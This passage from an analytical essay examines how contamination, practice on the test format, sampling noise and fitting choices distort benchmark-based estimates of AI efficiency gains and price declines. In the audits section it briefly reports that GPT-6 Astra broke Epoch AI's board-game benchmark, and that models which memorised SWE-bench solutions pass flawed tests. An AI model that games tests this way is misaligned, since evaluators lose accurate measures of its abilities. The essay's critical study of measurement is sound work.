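Experiments with GPT-2 Large support the same conclusion. When researchers continued pre-training the model on different kinds of contaminated data, text from the same domain as the test often raised scores as much as the test data itself. The result may not hold for current models, because GPT-2 Large is small and old and the effect varied between summarisation and question answering. But it matters for GSM1k because its questions have the same style as GSM8K's, so training on similar problems raises scores on both.

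### Giving every model the same practice

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) measured the effect of practice by giving every model more of it. The study tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and split them into those from before November 2023 and those from after. Around that time, developers began to report adding instructions and sample answers to pre-training data, rewriting text as questions, or choosing their data mix by its effect on benchmark scores.

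They described accuracy with the equation

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from guessing, C is training compute, and c is the compute at which scores begin to rise above guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much higher newer models score at equal compute. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Next, they fine-tuned every model on the same material, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 worked mathematics problems for GSM8K. Each model went through the material three times, which took very little compute compared with pre-training. Older models, some of which had started at the level of guessing, improved a lot, while newer models improved little. The newer models no longer had a significant lead on either test.

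On MMLU, the newer models' estimated lead after practice was −0.5 points. As a check, the researchers gave the newer models the training settings that suited them best and left the older models' settings alone. The lead rose only to +0.5 points. They also reproduced the original gap by fine-tuning some older models and comparing them with untouched copies, then removed it by fine-tuning both groups.

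Another experiment changed only the format of MMLU, which normally lists four answers for the model to choose from. In a "cloze" test, the researchers leave out the list and check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question.

| Test and format | Newer models' lead at equal compute | Lead after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, listed options | 7 points | not significant |
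| MMLU, cloze | not significant | not reported |
| ARC and HellaSwag, cloze | not significant | not reported |
| ARC and HellaSwag, listed options | about as large as on MMLU | not significant |
| GSM8K | 19 points | not significant |

The newer models' lead appears on HellaSwag and on ARC, a test of school science, when the answer options are listed, and it vanishes on MMLU when they are removed. Memorised questions can't easily explain this pattern. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the newer models were better at multiple-choice tests but didn't necessarily know more. This fits the evidence that recall of facts has hardly improved at a fixed model size.

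### How much of the newer models' advantage remained

A little of the progress remained. The researchers drew one line through the best scores at each level of compute for the older models and another for all models, then measured the area between them. After equal practice, the area was a sixth of its original size. The compute multiplier shrinks even faster because it is an exponential function of the score lead. If the slope stays the same, a lead worth 10 times the compute is worth only about 1.5 times when it falls to a sixth.

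Training on practice examples can by itself produce large efficiency multipliers. Older models needed about 10^22 FLOP before their MMLU scores rose above chance. After training on 64,000 practice examples, they needed about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. Someone who set the score threshold just above chance would count this as a roughly 17-fold efficiency gain.

Comparisons between developers changed too. Before practice, Qwen 1.5 was well ahead of Llama 2, and Pythia models of every size did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same line. Models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, with one moving 21, and an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking. Unequal practice could therefore explain some of the differences between developers that Mertens and colleagues call "secret sauce". Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that the problem extends to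 instruction-tuned models and to MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5, the two benchmarks behind Mertens and colleagues' estimates.

The same applies to some results on better training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the best training set in the DataComp-LM competition came from a filter that used a popular post-training dataset as its example of good text. Such a filter may favour pages that resemble test questions, which would raise benchmark scores even if models learned no more from those pages than from others.

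The mathematics result is harder to interpret than the MMLU result. MMLU's four-option format is a feature of the test, and few people need a model that can handle it. But 600,000 worked problems can teach a model mathematics, so the older models may have caught up by learning a skill that the newer ones already had. If so, the newer models' 19-point lead was real, and the result after equal practice shows only that a small amount of suitable data was enough to produce that lead. Scoring form and content separately, as Petty and colleagues do, would help to show whether the older models learned mathematics or only the form of the answers.

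The method also assumes that the benefit of practice levels off, and that the researchers supplied enough practice to reach that point. Suitable practice material may not exist for many tasks, and fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours of processor time, compared with 400 hours for testing them. The newest models date from mid-2024, before reasoning models, so the findings can't be applied directly to progress since then.

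Newer models could be more useful even if they scored no higher than older ones at equal training compute. Llama 3 8B nearly matched Llama 2 70B, and the two used similar training compute because Meta trained the smaller model on far more text. The smaller model is much cheaper to run, so the price of a given score fell even though the training-compute multiplier was close to 1.

### An index that depends on a few old benchmarks

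Leaks and practice can also distort scales that combine many benchmarks. Zhu built such a scale in order to measure AI prices, then tested how far the result depended on suspect benchmarks. The November 2026 version uses 21,024 posted prices, and estimates the capability of 782 models from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. It fits the equation

log(price) = α + β × capability + δ_t

where β measures how much more a more capable model costs when both are on sale in the same month, and δ_t tracks the price of a constant level of capability. Zhu refits the equation over successive 13-month periods, so β can change.

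From January 2025 to July 2026, the main version of the index fell about 1.7-fold a year (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4), or 0.51 a year in natural logarithms. Roodman's estimate is much higher, at 13-fold, partly because it tracks the cheapest way to reach each score, while this index averages over all models on sale. That doesn't explain the whole gap, since even the lowest price per token above a fixed level of capability fell only 1.6-fold or 2.3-fold a year in Zhu's data, depending on the level. The studies also cover different periods, and Roodman counts the tokens each answer needs.

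Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and the small versions of GPT-5 entered the data. From January to July 2026, the index didn't fall. An earlier version of the study reported a faster fall of 0.73 a year, but that version included August 2026, when the prices came from a different source. Zhu has also withdrawn the result on the price per completed task, so the study no longer supports the claim that this price stopped falling. The new estimates are too uncertain to show whether it rose or fell.

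Old and new models often share no recent benchmark, so ten "anchor" benchmarks link them on the capability scale. For each anchor, Zhu tested whether models with the same estimated capability scored differently depending on their release year, after allowing for the way scores flatten near the ceiling. Scores differed by release year on six of the nine anchors with enough data: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Zhu regards this as consistent with contamination but not proof of it. Practice is a plausible alternative, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues produced or removed such differences on four of the six without adding any test questions.

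Zhu then refitted the scale without the six. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. The rate of price decline changed much more, and the size of that change depends on how Zhu handled errors in the capability estimates. One method treats each estimate as exact. Regression calibration moves uncertain estimates towards the average for models that entered the market at the same time. The main method, plausible values, repeats the analysis with 20 random draws from the likely range for each model.

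| Treatment of error | Yearly log rate, all ten anchors | Without the six | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (1.7-fold) | 0.34 (1.4-fold) | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (2.1-fold) | 0.35 (1.4-fold) | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Estimates taken as exact | 0.89 (2.4-fold) | 0.38 (1.5-fold) | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |

The reduction of 0.51 in the last row happens to equal the main estimate of the yearly rate. Under plausible values, the reduction is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Using plausible values weakens the measured link between capability and price, because the random draws contain no information about prices, and so it also weakens the effect of removing benchmarks. The three treatments give widely different results when all ten anchors are included but nearly the same results without the six, which suggests that much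 of the difference came from those six benchmarks.

### Why rankings survive and rates don't

A ranking shows only which model is better, but a rate also depends on how much better it is. For example, two models sold in one year and two sold at the same prices the next year could be placed on two capability scales.

| Model | Price | Capability, scale A | Capability, scale B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, year 1 | $1 | 0 | 0 |
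| Strong, year 1 | $2 | 1 | 2 |
| Basic, year 2 | $1 | 3 | 3 |
| Strong, year 2 | $2 | 4 | 5 |

Both scales rank the four models in the same order, and average capability rises by 3 units on both. On scale A, each extra unit of capability doubles the price within a given year, so gaining 3 units at no extra cost amounts to an 8-fold (2^3) fall in price. On scale B, it takes two units to double the price, so the same gain amounts to a 2.8-fold (2^1.5) fall. The two estimates therefore differ by a factor of almost three.

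Much the same happened in Zhu's data. If the estimates are treated as exact, the average capability of models on sale rose by 1.48 standard deviations with all ten anchors and by 1.55 without the six. But dropping the six reduced the typical difference in log price for one standard deviation of capability from 1.00 to 0.48. The same improvement in capability was therefore worth about half as much in log price, so the estimated price fall shrank accordingly.

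Compute-equivalent gains have the same weakness because their formula divides one distance between scores by another. Researchers often defend a combined scale by showing that it ranks models much as other scales do. Similar rankings reasonably support using the scale for a leaderboard, but they are poor evidence for an efficiency multiplier, which depends on the distances between scores.

The exclusion doesn't prove that leaks inflated the original rate. Zhu chose the six benchmarks from the same data and acknowledges that removing them can't confirm that they were contaminated. Removing six of the ten anchors that link old and new models might have changed the spacing even if none were contaminated. The four remaining anchors may also be contaminated. Zhu's preferred test compares models released before and after a benchmark became public, which is closer to how a leak works. Seven anchors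 are too old for this test because almost every model came out after them. The other three, WeirdML, the mock AIME and METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, all failed it but remain in the reduced set.

### Newer tests and audits

A test with a known date avoids the problem of old anchors if researchers can compare models released before and after it. *Prescriptive Scaling* did this with the AIME 2025 competition and found no significant sign of a leak. But such a test stays fresh only for models released before it, so researchers need to keep replacing the questions.

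Private or recent questions don't help if the scoring is faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value as a measure of programming, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. Models had seen some of its problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A model that has memorized the accepted solution can therefore pass a test that rejects other correct ones. If newer, cheaper models had seen more of the problems than older ones, that exposure would account for part of the already uncertain price fall that *The Price of Progress* estimated on this benchmark.

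Epoch AI has since begun to audit benchmarks more widely. In October, Stewart (2026) announced its Benchmark Reviews in *The Epoch Brief*. The reviews classify benchmarks as verified, flawed or lacking enough information to judge. The same newsletter reports that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break Epoch AI's own board-game benchmark. New questions alone may not prevent this kind of failure.

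## Floors, ceilings and small samples

Even with fresh questions and fair scoring, luck affects the results. A model that can solve half of all problems of some kind will solve slightly more or fewer than half of any particular set of 198, and that difference changes the multiplier calculated with the formula for compute-equivalent gain. Estimated gains would therefore differ between benchmarks even if a method saved the same amount of training compute on all of them. How much they differ depends on the number of questions, the scaling slope and how close the scores are to the floor or ceiling.

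### From an error in a score to an error in compute

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. The score is an estimate of how well the model would do on the whole pool, and the standard error is the typical size of the miss. For questions marked right or wrong it is

SE = √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the score and n the number of questions. A score of 50% on 198 questions has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points.

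To convert this into compute, divide it by the local slope, which is how fast the score rises at that point on the S-curve. On a curve that runs from 0 to 100%, the local slope is k × p(1−p), where k is the scaling slope in logits per tenfold compute. The error in the logarithm of compute is then

SE / (k × p(1−p)) = 1 / (k × √(n × p(1−p)))

and 10 raised to that power is the multiplier that one standard error is worth.

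Guessing gives an expected score of 25% on a four-choice test, so the S-curve starts there. If q is the score after removing the benefit of guessing, then p = 0.25 + 0.75q, and the local slope becomes 0.75 × k × q(1−q). The table applies both versions to a test with 198 four-choice questions, the format of GPQA Diamond. It assumes a known scaling slope of 1.5, independent questions and one answer to each.

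| Score | Standard error, in points | Compute multiplier, ignoring guessing | Compute multiplier, adjusted for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 1.65 | 1.66 |
| 28% | 3.2 | 1.28 | 5.48 |

On the simple curve, one standard error at 50% correct corresponds to about a 1.2-fold difference in compute. With the adjustment, the difference is about 1.4-fold at 50%, 1.7-fold at 95% and 5.5-fold at 28%. It is larger at 95% than at 50% because the curve is so much flatter there, even though the standard error in percentage points is less than half as large.

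That last figure is rough because the curve bends sharply near the floor. Raising the score by one standard error corresponds to 3.3 times the compute, while lowering it by the same amount puts it below the guessing level, where no amount of compute matches it.

When the scaling slope is shallower, the same standard error corresponds to a larger difference in compute. With a slope of 0.25 logits instead of 1.5, one standard error at a score of 50% corresponds to about a sevenfold difference in compute, after adjusting for guessing.

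A gain also compares two scores, each with its own error. If the errors are independent, the combined error in the logarithm is about 1.4 times the error from one score. Suppose a method has the same true gain on ten benchmarks of this kind, and researchers estimate the gain on each benchmark by comparing one model that uses the method with one that doesn't. The highest estimate would typically be about 4 times the lowest if all the scores were near 50%, and about 9 times if they were near 95%. Near 28%, the formula gives a ratio of over a thousand, though some of the estimates would be undefined at that level.

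### Error bars on real benchmarks

The simple formula understates the standard error when questions come in groups. DROP, the reading test on which InstructGPT did badly, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, so one misread passage may lead to several wrong answers. Miller found that allowing for this grouping roughly tripled the standard error for Anthropic models. DROP therefore gives about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

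Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so comparing two models question by question removes some of the error that comes from the choice of questions. Asking each question several times averages out the randomness in a model's answers. In Miller's example, asking twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

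Miller also calculates the smallest difference between two models' scores that a 198-question test would detect 80% of the time. It is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten. (The stated correlation of 0.5 between the two models gives slightly lower figures, 12.9 and 6.8.) In the middle of the chance-adjusted curve above, these differences correspond to efficiency gains of a little over 3x and about 2x. A technique equivalent to doubling the compute would therefore often produce no significant improvement on a single run of such a test.

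These error bars rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the approximation fails on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, where it usually makes the error bars much too small. For example, if a model solves all 30 problems of an AIME competition, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model with a true success rate of 90% would get a perfect score about one time in 24.

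Epoch AI compared 33 of its own GPQA Diamond results with Artificial Analysis's results for the same models and found an average difference of 2.9 points. Both organisations used the same questions, so this difference comes from random variation in the answers and from details of prompting and scoring. Chance in which questions were chosen for the benchmark adds further uncertainty.

Adding questions doesn't remove every problem at the ceiling. Ho and colleagues note that errors in a benchmark can stop scores from reaching 100%. Suppose that 5% of the questions have a wrong official answer that no model gives. A model that improves from 85% to 93% appears to gain 0.85 logits, but measured against the true ceiling of 95% it gains 1.70. At a slope of 1.5, the estimated efficiency gain would be 14-fold rather than 3.7-fold. Refitting the curve with the right ceiling would also change the slope,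 so the net effect depends on which models analysts used to estimate the slope.

Ho and colleagues describe a similar problem at the floor. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores lie on the flat part of the curve, and the fit probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are.

### Errors in the slope

So far the scaling slope k has been an assumed value, but in practice it has its own error. Since log10(gain) = d/k, a small percentage error in k causes about the same percentage error in log10(gain). A 20% error changes a gain of 3 by a factor of about 1.2 and a gain of 1,000 by a factor of about 4. The largest gains are therefore the least certain, even when every benchmark has equally good data.

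TruthfulQA is an extreme case. InstructGPT's improvement in true and informative answers is about 20 standard errors, so luck can't explain it. But the slope comes from plain GPT-3's small rise with size, which is less than three standard errors. If the scores are treated as independent, the slope has a standard error of about 36%. The estimated gain is nearly a trillion, or about 12 powers of ten, so changing the slope by one standard error changes the estimate by more than 4 powers of ten, a factor of about 17,000.

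### One price trend recalculated

Epoch AI's estimate that prices fall by a factor of 9 to 900 per year is based partly on trend lines with only four data points, the minimum Epoch AI allows. One of these lines tracks the price of matching GPT-4o's score of 79% on MATH-500.

| Release date (2024) | Model | Days since first | Price per million tokens | log10 of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | GPT-4o | 0 | $7.50 | 0.875 |
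| 18 July | GPT-4o mini | 66 | $0.26 | −0.585 |
| 24 September | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 134 | $0.13 | −0.886 |
| 13 December | Phi 4 | 214 | $0.12 | −0.921 |

An ordinary least-squares line through the last column falls by 0.00782 a day, or 2.85 a year. Since 10^2.85 is about 710, this reproduces the published rate of about 700-fold a year. Small changes to the data give very different rates.

| Models in the fit | Yearly price fall |
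|---|---|
| All four | 710 times |
| Without GPT-4o, the first | 6 times |
| Without Phi 4, the last | 60,000 times |
| If GPT-4o mini had scored 78% instead of 79% | 3,000 times |

In the last row, GPT-4o mini misses the threshold, and a later, cheaper version of GPT-4o replaces it at $4.38. The one-point change is about half a standard error on a 500-question test. The usual 95% interval for the original line runs from a 460-fold yearly rise in price to a 230-million-fold fall. The interval isn't strictly valid, because a frontier price can't rise, but it shows roughly how uncertain a yearly rate is when estimated from four data points.

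GPT-4o's line on MATH Level 5 uses the same four models at the same prices, so two of the three steepest rates in Epoch AI's data come from the same calculation. Their agreement isn't evidence that prices fell equally fast on two benchmarks.

The steepest rate, for GPT-4o's level of performance on GPQA Diamond, is just as sensitive to small changes in scores. If Phi 4 had scored one point lower, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash would have set the end of the trend line instead, and the fall would have been about 150-fold a year rather than 900-fold. Epoch AI estimates that its scores on this test have a standard error of around 3 points.

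### How frontier fits select their points

A frontier fit uses the cheapest model that reaches a score threshold, which favours models with lucky scores. If a cheap model's true score is 3 points below the threshold and the standard error is 3 points, the model will pass 16% of the time. With ten such models on sale, there is an 82% chance that at least one will pass and can set the price. As more cheap models enter the market, the measured price falls even if methods haven't improved.

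Luck also affects the threshold, because Epoch AI sets one wherever a model beats all earlier models, and record scores tend to be partly lucky. The record-setting model is then probably weaker than its score suggests, so the true starting price for that level of ability was higher, and the measured price fall is too small. This partly cancels the bias from picking the cheapest model, but that bias is probably larger because many more models usually compete to be the cheapest than to set the record.

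Frontier fits for training compute have the same weakness, because a model is more likely to be on the frontier if outsiders have underestimated its compute. This may partly explain why Scher's estimates range from 2 to 30,000 across score thresholds. Luck can also inflate Davidson and colleagues' lower bounds. For example, the gain of more than 130 on TruthfulQA depends on a lead of only about 0.6 standard errors.

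Another bias comes from starting each line at the record-setting model's launch price. On MATH-500, the price fell 62-fold in all, including a 29-fold drop in the first step, when OpenAI released a smaller model nine weeks after GPT-4o. Dropping the first point from every line would show how much the rates depend on such steps, though it wouldn't always lower them. For GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond, it raises the rate from about 900 to 2,900, because the price fell fastest at the end.

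Converting to a yearly rate then magnifies short, steep falls, because analysts raise each fall to the power of 365 divided by the number of days it took. The 29-fold drop in 66 days becomes more than 100-million-fold a year. Spread over three years, the same drop would be about 3-fold a year.

The four-point minimum adds to this effect. A threshold that a model first reached in mid-2024 could enter the analysis only if at least three later models set new low prices by early 2025. Thresholds whose prices fell slowly may have had too few points, so the newest lines overrepresent fast falls. When Epoch AI excluded data from before January 2024, the median rate rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. Epoch AI interprets this as a recent acceleration, which may be right, but shorter lines would also give more extreme rates even if there had been no acceleration.

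### How the scoring rule creates jumps

Researchers have long debated whether large models suddenly gain "emergent" abilities that smaller ones lack. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. In their simple model, the chance of getting one token right rises smoothly with the number of parameters N:

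chance per token = exp(−(N/c)^α), with α below zero

If a test gives credit only when all L tokens of an answer are right, and errors are independent, the score is roughly the per-token accuracy raised to the power L. For a five-token answer, a rise in per-token accuracy from 50% to 90% takes the score from 3% to 59%, so steady improvement in per-token accuracy looks like a sudden jump in the score.

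"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on longer answers jumped suddenly as the models got larger when only fully correct answers counted, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct them. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance, though on a short test they can appear to have no ability. For example, a model that gets each of five digits right 30% of the time will answer about 1 question in 400 correctly, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100.

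A score of zero is hard to use in efficiency estimates because its logit is minus infinity. Scoring rules also affect the estimated gain when analysts have to guess how scores rise with compute. Suppose ten times the compute raises a model's per-digit accuracy on five-digit answers from 60% to 80%. Without extra compute, one technique raises it to 70% and another raises it to 90%. The table shows each gain as estimated from a straight line through the unimproved model's two scores.

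| Score | Scale of the straight line | Gain if accuracy reaches 70% | Gain if accuracy reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits correct | Percentages | 3.2 | 32 |
| Digits correct | Logits | 2.8 | 67 |
| Whole answers correct | Percentages | 2.3 | 113 |
| Whole answers correct | Logits | 3.1 | 42 |

The true gain here doesn't depend on the scoring rule, because a larger model that matches the technique on digits will also match it on whole answers. With the full curve, all four rows would therefore agree. The estimates are close when the technique's score lies between the two known scores, but differ by a factor of 3.5 when it lies beyond them. Many of the largest published gains are extrapolated beyond known scores.

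In Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis of BIG-bench, two scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the correct option most likely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues more generally that if an underlying score rises steadily with the logarithm of scale, and the benchmark records only whether it exceeds a threshold, the recorded result can jump from 0 to 1. Someone who tests only two model sizes, one on each side of the jump, can't tell whether a technique that crosses it is equivalent to using 1.1 times the compute or 100 times.

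Some jumps remain even with a smoother score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models assigned to the correct answer on MMLU and on C-Eval, another multiple-choice test. Performance still began to rise only after prediction error in pre-training fell below a certain point. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, says that jumps remain on some tasks, such as modular arithmetic and certain kinds of translation, whichever scoring rule researchers use. It also criticizes the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps, because scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% at four model sizes would fall below its cut-off, although the last step looks like a clear jump. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that real jumps are impossible.

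*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes a source of noise that extra test questions can't reduce. Researchers trained small models on addition several times, changing only the random starting point, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. The results fell into two clusters, even with a continuous measure of error. On a skill like this, comparing one run with a technique to one run without it could show a very large gain or none, depending on which cluster each run landed in.

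### Subtracting the noise

A random-effects model separates real differences between benchmarks from noise. It treats each estimated log multiplier as the sum of an average, a real deviation for that benchmark and a random error. If the errors are independent of each other and of the real deviations, their variances add, so

real variance ≈ observed variance − average squared standard error

Suppose five benchmarks give multipliers of 2, 4, 5, 10 and 20. The variance of their base-10 logarithms is 0.147, so a typical deviation from the average is a factor of 2.4. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.3 on the log scale, or a factor of 2, noise accounts for 0.3² = 0.09 of that variance. The remaining 0.057 corresponds to a typical real deviation of a factor of 1.7. With standard errors of 0.4, noise would account for 0.16, which is more than the observed variance, so the estimate of real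 variation would be zero despite the tenfold range.

*The Price of Progress* gives a yearly price fall with a 90% interval for GPQA Diamond, the mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified, which is enough to try this on real data. Dividing the width of each interval on a log scale by 3.29 gives an approximate standard error.

| Sample | Observed variance | Variance expected from noise | Estimated real variance |
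|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 0.046 | 0.115 | 0 |
| All models | 0.103 | 0.067 | 0.036 |

Among frontier models, the three rates differ less than expected from noise alone. Among all models, the variance left after subtracting noise corresponds to a typical real deviation of a factor of about 1.5, but this variance is also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Three benchmarks are too few to show that the real rates are the same. SWE-bench Verified contributes most of the noise. Without that benchmark, the frontier estimates for the other two leave a typical deviation of a factor of 1.3. The true rate for the mock AIME could be anywhere from 0.6 to 8 times the rate for GPQA Diamond. The calculation also treats the errors as independent, although the three fits use many of the same models and prices.

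Few other studies allow even this much. Epoch AI publishes the prices and scores behind its lines but doesn't give an interval for each rate, and the lines share so many models that their errors can't be independent. Davidson and colleagues mostly give lower bounds without error estimates, though readers can calculate the sampling error of a single comparison from the number of questions. Mertens and colleagues compare only two benchmarks, which is too few for a useful estimate of dispersion.

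The subtraction also doesn't remove differences due to method, because a reported standard error is calculated as if the chosen method were right. In *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve*, the choice of line-fitting method alone changed the yearly rate for Aider Polyglot about a hundredfold.

### Differences too large for noise

Noise doesn't explain the slow progress on factual recall. The yearly gain of 1.3 in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* is about 12 standard errors below the general trend of 11, if we treat that trend as exact. The trend is also uncertain, but its error would have to be very large to explain the gap.

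The difference between Minerva's gains on two mathematics tests is also too large to be explained by sampling error. The logit formula gave gains of 225 on MATH and 6 on GSM8K. With 5,000 and 1,319 questions, the sampling errors in both the improvement and the slope change each gain by a factor of only about 1.2, and the gap between the gains is around 15 standard errors. The gap could still come from using the wrong curve, since plain PaLM started at 1.5% on MATH and Minerva scored higher than even the largest PaLM model. Leaked questions and practice could also produce a gap this large, because they push scores in the same direction on every run and a larger sample doesn't average them out.

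## How many separate abilities the scores reveal

Three benchmarks are too few to separate real differences between skills from noise, but public leaderboards have scores for thousands of models on dozens of tests. Researchers have used these scores to study how many separate abilities explain them. If there were only one ability, and extra compute and better methods both improved scores through it, a better method would reduce the training compute needed by the same factor on every benchmark. Most studies find one dominant ability, but whether that makes efficiency gains uniform depends on why it dominates.

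### Components, factors and a worked example

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a single general ability explained this. Language models show the same pattern, and researchers study it with two related methods.

Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models. This is the first component, and its share of variance is the fraction of all the variation in the table that it reproduces. The second component captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. Factor analysis starts from an equation:

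score of model m on benchmark b = λ_b1 × F_m1 + λ_b2 × F_m2 + … + e_mb

Each F is one of the model's abilities. Each λ, called a loading, is how much weight that ability has in the benchmark score, and e is whatever is specific to that score, including noise. To decide how many components to keep, researchers usually run a parallel analysis, which generates random tables of the same size and keeps only the components larger than those in the random tables.

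In a hypothetical example, four models span a thousandfold range of training compute. On every test, each tenfold increase in compute adds one logit to the score. The rest of the score depends on the training data, which favours mathematics and code for models A and D and facts for models B and C.

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Maths | Programming | Recall | Maths, compute removed | Programming, compute removed | Recall, compute removed |
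|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^22 | −1.2 | −1.3 | −1.8 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| B | 10^23 | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| C | 10^24 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| D | 10^25 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.3 |

The first component of the raw scores accounts for 95% of the variance, so most analysts would report a single general factor, but the remaining 5% includes a 16-fold spread in compute-equivalent gains across skills. At equal compute, A's recipe scores 0.6 logits higher than B's on mathematics, 0.4 higher on programming and 0.6 lower on recall. Its compute-equivalent gain over B's recipe is therefore 4 on mathematics, 2.5 on programming and 0.25 on recall.

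The general factor here comes almost entirely from the range of compute. Mathematics and recall scores correlate at +0.87 across these four models. If the same recipes had used amounts of compute within a factor of two of each other, the correlation would have been −0.76.

Finding several factors doesn't prove that gains differ, either. Suppose there are two abilities, that ten times the compute raises them by s1 and s2, and that a new method raises them by m1 and m2. Then

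log10(gain on b) = (λ_b1 × m1 + λ_b2 × m2) / (λ_b1 × s1 + λ_b2 × s2)

If a method raises both abilities in the same proportion as compute does, its efficiency gain is the same on every benchmark. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 1 to both abilities, but the method adds 1 to reasoning and only 0.1 to knowledge, the gain is 10x on a pure reasoning test, 3.5x on an even mixture and 1.3x on a pure knowledge test. So how much the gain varies across benchmarks depends less on the number of abilities than on whether the method and compute improve them in the same proportions.

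### One factor or three

*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 88 from the leaderboard of GLUE, an older set of language tests. One factor accounted for 85% of the variance in scores. Its correlation with model size was 0.49, so size explains about a quarter of the variation in the factor. Some of the rest could still reflect scale, because parameter count is only a rough proxy for training compute.

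Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which were reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *ADELE technical blog* presents this result as conflicting with Ilić's single factor, and attributes the conflict partly to test collections that don't yet cover the relevant abilities. The samples also differ. Ilić used many models but few kinds of test, which leaves little room for a second factor. Burnell and colleagues used almost as many tasks as models, and Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that their statistical fit was poor.

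Studies from 2026 mostly agree with Ilić on the size of the first factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models' scores on ten common benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. Parallel analysis did not support a second factor. The paper treats this result partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which measure much the same thing.

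*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance in scores, and that up to three components were larger than expected by chance. Two dimensions sometimes predicted unseen scores better than three did, but in other cases more than three worked better.

Even scores on creative work seem to reflect one factor. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains, and one factor explained 81.5% of the variance. The share was still 76.8% after the researchers removed the part of each score that a measure of fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) could predict. Creativity is therefore more than a by-product of this kind of reasoning. Training compute could still have raised scores in all six domains.

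These percentages aren't strictly comparable. Some are shares of all the variance, while others are shares of only the variance that tests have in common, and a handful of similar tests will give a higher share than forty varied ones. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a "bifactor" model that is better suited to studying dispersion. Each answer depends on a general factor and a second factor specific to its benchmark. The benchmark factor would capture whatever helps on one test but not on others, including leaked questions and practice on the format. The model assumes that the two kinds of factor are unrelated, which the paper describes as unlikely.

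### Families that differ in how well they use compute

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) added compute to the analysis. In standard benchmark scores for about 100 public models, the first component explained about 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first component was close to an average of all the tests. The second gave most weight to mathematics and code, and the third to programming.

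Within a family of models, each of these abilities rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

ability = ν_family + θ_family × log(compute)

A benchmark's score is then an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the abilities, with the same weights for every model family. On this account, families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into abilities. Two models with equal abilities should therefore get equal scores on a new test, even if one took ten times as much compute to train.

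This lets Ruan and colleagues express any model's performance as the compute that a reference family, such as Llama 2, would have needed to match it. The figure is effectively a compute-equivalent gain. It can differ between tests because each family has a separate line for each ability, rather than a single number for efficiency. A family could be efficient at mathematics and ordinary at everything else and still fit the equations. The claim that a few abilities suffice is therefore compatible with large differences in gains, provided the differences follow those abilities.

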